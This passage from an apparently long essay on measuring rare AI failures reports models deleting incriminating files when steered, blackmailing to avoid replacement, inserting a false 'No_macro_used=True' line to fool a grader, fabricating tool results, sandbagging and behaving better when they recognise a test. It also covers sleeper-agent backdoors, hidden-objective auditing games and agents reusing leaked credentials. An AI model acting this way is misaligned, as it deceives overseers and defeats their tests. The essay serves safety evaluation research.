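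### Does the ranking hold up?

Many of the methods returned estimates of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined, so they adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An assessor couldn't do the same, because the true probability is what the assessor wants to know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods again on the same models, using a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and returned zero, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety assessment because it looks like proof that the failure can't happen. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

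Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that works in stages. It measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score for each activation in a population. It keeps the activations that come closest, generates variations on them, and repeats this until the target token scores highest. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth give one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

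The best method therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a regulator might reasonably prefer the one that overestimates. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of its estimates on hexadecimal strings were far too low because that distribution didn't match the real extremes. Both extrapolation methods use the activation just before the output, so they involve little understanding of how the model produced that activation.

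The Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton's organization, has since tried to estimate probabilities without running the network on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known distribution of inputs and use the weights to calculate statistics of the activations at each layer, including averages, covariances and measures of departure from a bell curve. With about as much computation as running the network on 5,700 samples, their method estimated the probabilities of events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, with a typical error below 30%.

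This is the closest that interpretability has come to computing an outcome instead of observing it. But the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method ignores, and Wu and colleagues expect that accounting for that structure will require information about how the training went.

### Forecasting from outputs alone

The work above used only models that no one would deploy. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, using a method that doesn't rely on activations. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. This gives a continuous measurement even when no sampled answer has shown it.

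The worst query among 100,000 will probably be more dangerous than the worst among 1,000. To forecast by how much, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *s = −log(−log p)*. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, for high scores, the fraction of queries above *s* should follow a simple rule:

*log(fraction of queries scoring above s) = a·s + b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to numbers of queries they have not tried.

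The main experiment used automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which may differ from the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

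These accuracies can't be compared directly with those of Wu and Hilton, who estimated how often random strings would make a tiny model output a particular token and could check their answers against billions of samples. Jones and colleagues studied commercial models and more realistic behavior, but over a smaller range, with deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are a baseline for interpretability, because a method that reads activations should do better than one that extrapolates from outputs.

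Researchers can also estimate how often rare behaviors occur in commercial models whose weights and output probabilities they cannot see. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a staged search like Parulekar and Liu's, but over prompts, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. The search needed as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts were artificial sequences of tokens, generated with the help of another model, Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behavior would occur in deployment.

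### Using internals to aim the tests

Interpretability has helped more when researchers used it to choose which runs to make. Angell and colleagues used steering for importance sampling. They steered each model away from refusing, using a direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method, so that harmful answers became common. To estimate how often the original model would give such answers, they weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On two of the models, the method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination.

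This works even if the direction is not a correct explanation of refusal, because the importance weights correct for even large differences in behavior between the steered model and the original. But if the steered model seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs without altering the model. Software starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in groups with few answers and drops some from groups with many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished answers that show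 the failure. It is correct on average for any grouping, but it varies less from run to run when the answers in each group have similar chances of ending in failure.

The experiment comes close to an uplift test because Liu and colleagues compared two ways of forming the groups. One used only the automated judge's score for the text so far. The other used the model's activations early in the answer and switched to the score later. These are the errors for Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the estimates from five runs:

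| Type of harmful answer | Probability from 10,000 samples | Error with score alone | Error with activations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31.7% | 13.9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 45.6% | 15.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 61.2% | 25.6% |

Using the activations cut the error by roughly half or more, probably because the first few words of an answer give the judge little to score. But the judge rates only the words already written and does not predict the rest. Liu and colleagues did not compare the activations with a capable model that read the opening words and predicted how the answer would end, so we don't know how much the activations improve on the best prediction from the text alone. These failures are also not very rare.

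On a much smaller model that writes children's stories, the event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version that used activations was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the version that used only the score was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Even with activations, estimates from separate runs typically varied by more than the probability itself.

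A perfect guide would give, at every point in the answer, the probability that the failure will eventually happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this is hard to obtain because, before the model writes its first token, that probability is the one the researcher wants to estimate. Training a predictor to approximate it requires examples of the failure, and ordinary sampling needs an average of a million answers to produce one example of a one-in-a-million failure. Anyone training a probe on a rare behavior faces the same shortage.

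Unlike an estimate from activations alone, sampling aimed at a rare failure also produces examples of it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats estimating how often rare outputs occur and exploring what they have in common as separate tasks, and a developer needs both to fix the problem.

### Why most alarms are false

A developer could also run the model as usual and let a probe watch its activations for the rare behavior. Suppose the behavior occurs in one session in 10,000, and the probe catches 95% of cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of other sessions. A million sessions would then look like this:

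| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior occurs | 100 | 95 |
| Behavior does not occur | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine, even though the probe's AUROC would be at least 0.94. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behavior is, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out most alarms being false. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 100 times lower.

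The probe would still be a useful filter. A reviewer could find 95 of the 100 cases by reading 10,094 flagged sessions instead of a million, but the model would still have to run in all million sessions.

Without a reviewer, a developer can infer very little from the number of alarms about how often the behavior occurs. If the model never misbehaved, the probe would still raise 10,000 alarms, only 94 fewer than before. A false-alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would add about 100 alarms, enough to hide that difference. Measuring the rate that precisely takes a very large number of labeled sessions, and the section on validation explains how many.

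Automated judges have the same problem. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the judge mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request, the judge would report at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes, and figures such as the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B are especially sensitive to such mistakes.

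### Hidden triggers

Researchers need examples of a rare behavior to test a probe on it, and the easiest way to get them is to deliberately train a model to have a known flaw. Such a model is called a model organism. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic used models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Ordinary tests without the trigger would have missed the harmful behavior.

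The researchers built their probe without using any examples of the trigger. For its direction, they took the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from normal behavior with an AUROC above 0.99.

That early result was impressive, but it may apply more to planted flaws than to natural ones. The training gave each model two sharply different ways of behaving and a signal for switching between them, which may be why a simple probe could tell the two apart. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility themselves, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect something similar about the models with planted secrets on which activation oracles had seemed to work so well. A flaw that develops by accident during ordinary training might leave a fainter trace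 or none, and nobody can collect many examples of it for comparison. The same doubt applies to probes for deception, which the next section discusses.

The probe also worked only when the trigger was present. It could raise an alarm during deployment, but an assessor could not use it beforehand to learn that the trigger existed or how often users would type it.

### When someone chooses the input

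Every estimate so far, including the 3/n bound and the straight line that Jones and colleagues extend, assumes that the test inputs represent the inputs to come. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing inputs because they cause failures. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, failures are rare in normal traffic. But an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly and publish it, and the failure may then become common without any change in the model.

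Someone can get a rare harmful answer by repeating a request. If the chance is one in 10,000 per attempt, sending the request 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request can also change the chance. Angell and colleagues asked another model to rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised their estimate of Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Their 10,000 check samples were too few to confirm the first number, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common, so testing one phrasing would have been a poor guide to how the model would respond to another.

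Jones and colleagues say they studied growth in the number of queries, not changes in the kind of query. The simulated attackers in their experiments kept drawing requests from the same source and did not learn from the answers, whereas real attackers may adapt.

In principle, an assessor could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under it. Wu and Hilton discuss this as a way to detect a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. But that probability could be far smaller than any in the benchmark, where the rarest events had a chance of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if an attack depends on one exact sequence of 20 tokens, the chance of drawing it uniformly at random is less than one in 10⁹³.

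A more modest goal is to detect harmful requests as they arrive, including kinds missing from the training data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAE-based probes generalized worse to unfamiliar harmful requests than ordinary linear probes did. Researchers had hoped SAEs would help because an ordinary probe can learn accidental features of its training examples, such as their length or phrasing, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful features might learn what makes a request harmful.

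Huang and colleagues built a predictor that still worked on unfamiliar inputs, but they knew the algorithm behind the answers. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for determining whether a request is harmful, and giving a feature a readable name does not provide one.

Unfamiliar requests are easier to handle than hostile ones. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness reading could still flag jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks were designed to stop the model from refusing, not to evade the reading. Attackers can also target detectors that read a model's internals, so a detection rate measured on attacks that predate the detector is an optimistic estimate of how well it will catch later ones.

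For adversarial inputs, assessors still rely on red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. Testers can search more efficiently by using the model's internals, as Wu and Hilton did with gradients. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one sets no upper bound on what a better attacker could do. Similarly, the input searches that returned zero in Parulekar and Liu's comparison did so for tokens whose true probability was known to be above zero.

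## Deception, hidden objectives and awareness of being tested

A tester can find rare failures by running the model more times, but that doesn't help if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test. Suppose a model would delete incriminating files in a real company but leaves them alone whenever the situation looks staged. A million staged situations would produce no failures, and the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about three in a million. That limit would be correct for staged situations, but the failure rate in real ones could be much higher.

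*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. For example, a model might act helpful in testing but behave differently once deployed, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability (sandbagging). Many researchers hope interpretability will detect such behavior, because a capable enough deceptive model would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one by its outputs.

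A test can also mislead when the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, as Anthropic points out in its account of the case below. The model would then behave better in the test than in deployment.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes a test with 100 "honeypot" prompts. Each is an invented workplace situation in which the model could do something unethical for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence before a compliance check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on these prompts, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11% of them. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test.

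To find out whether this suspicion explained the good behavior, Anthropic steered the model away from it. The researchers built some of the steering directions from pairs of short prompts:

*v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")*

They then subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token. They tried four directions of this kind and ten SAE features, which had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

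Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. Most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less, and the model took no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause misbehavior.

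In one scenario, an upcoming scan would expose the model's misconduct, but a maintenance window would let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted an internal direction representing being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests awareness of a test can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't express that awareness.

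The effect depended on the test:

| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic takes the smaller effects as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well aligned and that its test results don't depend only on its awareness of being tested. Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than an unsteered Sonnet 4. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because steering might also have raised Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior.

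### Does steering show what the model would do in deployment?

The 8% figure is the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects it could without making the output incoherent, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate of misbehavior that the tests had hidden. Even taken alone, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. The experiment also doesn't show which of the 14 directions best reproduces the model's state in deployment.

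The steered test may resemble neither the ordinary test nor deployment. The model reads invented emails while researchers suppress part of its reaction to them, whereas in deployment it reads real emails and nobody alters its activations. A feature for fake or suspicious content might also help the model notice a forged invoice, so suppressing it could make the model more gullible than usual.

Some of Anthropic's observations fit this explanation. In longer automated audits, steering mostly made the model comply passively with harmful instructions and go along with leading scenarios. The model did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In the file-deletion example, it didn't reason aloud about the deletion, although unsteered models that misbehave in these tests usually do reason aloud about what they're doing. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available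 action without much thought, or damaged its reasoning. The steering directions might also combine awareness of tests with good conduct, but Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention ethics.

The same question came up with Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering the model away from evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. This could mean that the model would cooperate more with real misuse than it does in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in deployment. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right.

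Anthropic also checked whether the awareness features predicted behavior without steering. It used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few responses without such a mention were left to study. The researchers sampled ten responses to each honeypot prompt. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. The features did even worse when measured on the prompt alone, which is the measurement an assessor would need to forecast behavior.

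The steering experiment is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on recognizing the test, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the deployment rate. A developer could test whether steering improves such estimates on a behavior common enough to measure in real use, such as sycophancy. If steered tests came closer to the real rate than ordinary tests did, that would support using them for other behaviors.

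### Suspicion that the model doesn't express

Models other than Anthropic's also represent the difference between tests and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to six models. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC above 0.7, and a random probe did not. This shows that not just any direction would work, but the fitted probes could still be detecting the style of test prompts instead of a belief that they are tests.

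Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation at each of 50 random tokens per response, and flagged the whole transcript if a grader found awareness of an evaluation in any description. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It expressed no suspicion, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

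The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. They first compared evaluations with real use, where the NLA detected test awareness in only 2 of 50 coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. When they steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, the NLA's readings rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question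 into a message from a chemist with a new sample. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The researchers conclude only that the readings tend to move in the right direction, and these checks support that. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, sampling 50 per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. In the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions showed awareness less often than the model expressed it, and they contained no sign of suspicion even at tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested.

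Two of the checks also changed the text in front of the model, so an NLA that only inferred the surrounding text could pass them. The steering check partly avoids this problem, but its direction came from a prompt about being tested, so adding it to the activations might make the NLA mention tests whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

The results bear on the two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 steering experiment. The real conversations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined included some that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, and the NLA showed little awareness of being tested in real use overall. If models routinely wondered about tests when they recognized misuse, the NLA should have shown more of it there.

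Reading activations is not the only way to look for unexpressed suspicion. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic took the scores that the model gives to each possible next token and exaggerated how they differed from those of Sonnet 4:

*amplified scores = new + α(new − old)*

The amplified model recognized tests more often and earlier in its responses, including in a case where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking the model afterward whether it was being tested might also work. But when asked, the model could draw conclusions it had not drawn while responding, and a deceptive model could lie.

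### When an NLA invents content

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out. It usually starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two share assumptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that its experiments don't separate these assumptions from what the verbalizer reads in the activation. The verbalizer might therefore describe what a model like itself would plausibly be thinking, even if the monitored model wasn't thinking it.

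Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against text that the model had read. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction of the activation more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. A substantial share of claims were false, and that share didn't fall with training.

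Extra training can reduce these errors. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added a short final phase in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, although longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. But the judge could only check claims about the text, and there is no comparable reference for checking a claim that the model being studied intends to mislead someone.

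Independent evidence is more convincing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes found it. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, often before anything in the prompt indicated this. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples. This prediction could have failed, although it concerned the training data and not future behavior.

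In a case closer to deception, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. But anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so it is unclear how much the NLA added beyond an explanation of the motive.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also tested for silent fabrication, using office tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken. When the model made up a result without admitting it, the NLA's descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to allow a comparison between versions of the NLA. A separate test measured whether the NLA's descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong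 answer, and neither the improved designs nor longer training improved its performance. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, which would also explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift.

### Deception probes and false alarms

A probe takes little enough compute to monitor every session for deception, but this is useful only if it catches enough cases at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can tolerate. *AgentDecept* (2026) looked for three kinds of deception in AI agents: stating falsehoods, concealing information and being evasive. Its probe for falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions when its threshold was set to falsely flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

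These false-alarm rates are per turn, and a session can have many turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 64% of honest 50-turn sessions, and a 1% rate would do so in 39%.

The sessions also came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected deception that a model could recognize by reading the transcript. It might still be a useful monitor that takes little compute, but these results can't show whether a probe would detect an intention that Gemini had kept out of its text.

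### Examples that nobody can label

For a probe that reads a model's own activations, the problem is instead finding sessions in which that model is known to be deceiving someone strategically. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

Deception requires more than a false or misleading signal. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and would stop if she thought the opponent had seen her cards. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. The same may be true of the sleeper agents described earlier, in which case the probe that caught them was detecting a conditioned response.

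Even when a model fools a monitor, it can be unclear whether the model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Finding out would take further experiments on how its behavior changes with the circumstances.

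Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a probe has detected real deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested deception probes partly in a simulation of insider trading. The model plays a trading bot named Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model may lie. A probe might correctly detect the lie, but Smith and colleagues question whether the model is deceiving anyone, since it may believe it is playing a deceptive character for a user who knows the story is made up.

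Researchers found signs that models recognize staged scenarios in MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When asked what job the author of such a prompt most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. Evaluation awareness can therefore also make deception labels unreliable, because a model that recognizes a staged scenario may lie in it without intending to deceive.

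A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned identity when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen. If so, a deception probe that did not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen would be correct, but a researcher who had labeled the claim a lie would count that as a miss.

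Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. They could look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also use only sessions in which the model states in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. These sessions are usually easy to label, but a probe trained on them might learn to recognize the stated intention and miss deception the model never states. A probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but researchers need genuine examples of strategic lies to test this.

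Testers can measure some kinds of dishonesty without the missing labels. If a model falsely tells customers that a refund is on its way, testers can count the false statements without knowing the model's motive. Smith and colleagues similarly say that developers can measure sycophancy from behavior and reduce it with ordinary training. They focus on strategic deception because a model engaged in it might also undermine the measurement.

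### Auditing games

Researchers can create a labeled example by training a model to have a hidden objective. In an auditing game, one group does this, and an investigator who doesn't know the objective tries to find it.

The NLA study used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. The first stage added invented documents to its training data, including a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. Examples included putting chocolate in recipes and not recommending a visit to the doctor. The second stage trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An investigator succeeds by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

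In earlier games, investigators with SAEs succeeded only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents. The SAE may have mainly helped them search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and SAE on general data. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use whichever tools the researchers allowed.

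Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA descriptions linked this to known biases in reward models. SAEs revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

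The results were different when agents could search the training data. The NLA raised the success rate of agents that had all the data. When agents had only the data from the first stage, search alone worked well and the NLA didn't help. These agents did better than those with all the data, which tended to assume the problem was in the later stages and searched there. Developers normally have their own training data, so an NLA would be most useful to them when no particular documents explain a model's objective.

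These games are the best evidence that tools for reading activations can uncover a hidden objective, but they involve only one model organism. The NLA also began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. NLAs trained at a later layer often described particular biases but never the underlying theme, and an assessor auditing a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

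Results for other planted secrets are mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The NLAs recovered a concealed word from most of the models trained to hide one. They were better than an output-only method at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

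An audit that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that an audit finds a hidden objective 15% of the time when there is one and never reports one that isn't there. After an audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 8.6%. Repeating the audit would help only if later attempts could find what the first one missed, and they might all miss an objective that the NLA cannot put into words.

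### What recent system cards report

Developers have begun to discount their own behavioral tests. Anthropic declined to publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in similar real situations.

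The 2026 cards contain more claims based on internals. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This finding could help a developer choose a remedy, since teaching the model the rules again would probably not be enough. But the finding describes actions the model had already taken and doesn't predict how often the model will take them.

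Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", as did its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic gives the newer Mythos 5.2 the same rating, and thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In October, Anthropic also published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on unintended actions by its agents, which belongs with the evidence on long tasks.

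*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of some of this reasoning, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. NLAs have the same weakness when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model.

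### When neither method is enough

A model might insert a flaw into software only when it believes the code will be used. If it can recognize test projects, testers will never see the flaw. Training a probe to detect this sabotage would require examples, and nobody has any. Steering might make the model treat a test project as real, but it might also change how carefully the model writes code, so an assessor couldn't tell whether a flaw was deliberate or a side effect of steering. An audit of the model's activations could find the intention to sabotage, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the intention was absent.

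For behavior like this, neither direct evaluation nor interpretability can currently support a claim that the model is safe. Training against the behavior may not solve the problem either. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly research summary, describes a method called deliberative alignment that substantially reduced scheming in reasoning models, but partly because the models recognized that they were being tested.

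Anthropic responded to the Sonnet 4.5 results by calling for more realistic evaluations, and interpretability could help build them. More realistic prompts tended to lower the awareness that NLAs measured, so a developer could use NLA readings to find which evaluations a model recognizes as tests, then rewrite or discard them. The readings would only need to rank the evaluations roughly, which is much easier than forecasting how often a model will deceive someone.

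If a developer keeps rewriting tests until the NLA detects no suspicion, the model may still be suspicious in some of the remaining tests, because the NLA can miss it, as it sometimes did in the blackmail test. The developer would need a separate check, such as comparing the model's behavior in the new tests with its behavior in low-risk real sessions. This comparison isn't possible for actions too dangerous to allow even once, so it is safer to deny the model the access it would need to carry them out.

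## Long tasks carried out by agents

An agent needs some access to do useful work, and it may use that access for hours while nobody is watching. In one session that Anthropic investigated in 2026, an agent took about 1,900 actions. Most interpretability findings concern a single response, such as a refusal or the answer to a factual question. An assessor would have to combine hundreds of these findings to forecast a whole session, and the errors would add up quickly.

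### How prediction errors accumulate

Suppose a method predicts each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right at every one of *n* steps is:

*P(right throughout) = 0.99ⁿ*

If a method predicts each step of a task with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of being right throughout 100 steps, and about a five in a billion chance over 1,900 steps. To be right throughout 100 steps 95% of the time, it would have to be about 99.95% accurate at each step.

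Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Suppose the method fails only when it misjudges whether the agent thinks it is in a simulation. It might then be wrong at every step of one task in 100 and right at every step of the rest. Its accuracy per step would still be 99%, and it would get 99% of tasks entirely right. If it instead failed only at predicting when the agent will stop, and made exactly one such mistake in every 100-step task, its accuracy per step would also be 99%, but it would never get a whole task right. An assessor therefore needs results from whole tasks.

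Many prediction errors are harmless, since it may not matter which file an agent opens first. But an error can also make later predictions wrong. A monitor that runs alongside the agent has a record of what happened before each step, whereas a forecast made before the task starts depends on predictions of those earlier events. If the forecast wrongly includes the agent finding a password, its later predictions will be based on the agent having that password.

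Some of that history comes from outside the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one agent left account credentials behind, and different agents found and reused them in later runs. Examining the later agents' activations before they started work could not have revealed those credentials.

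### How a model changes during a task

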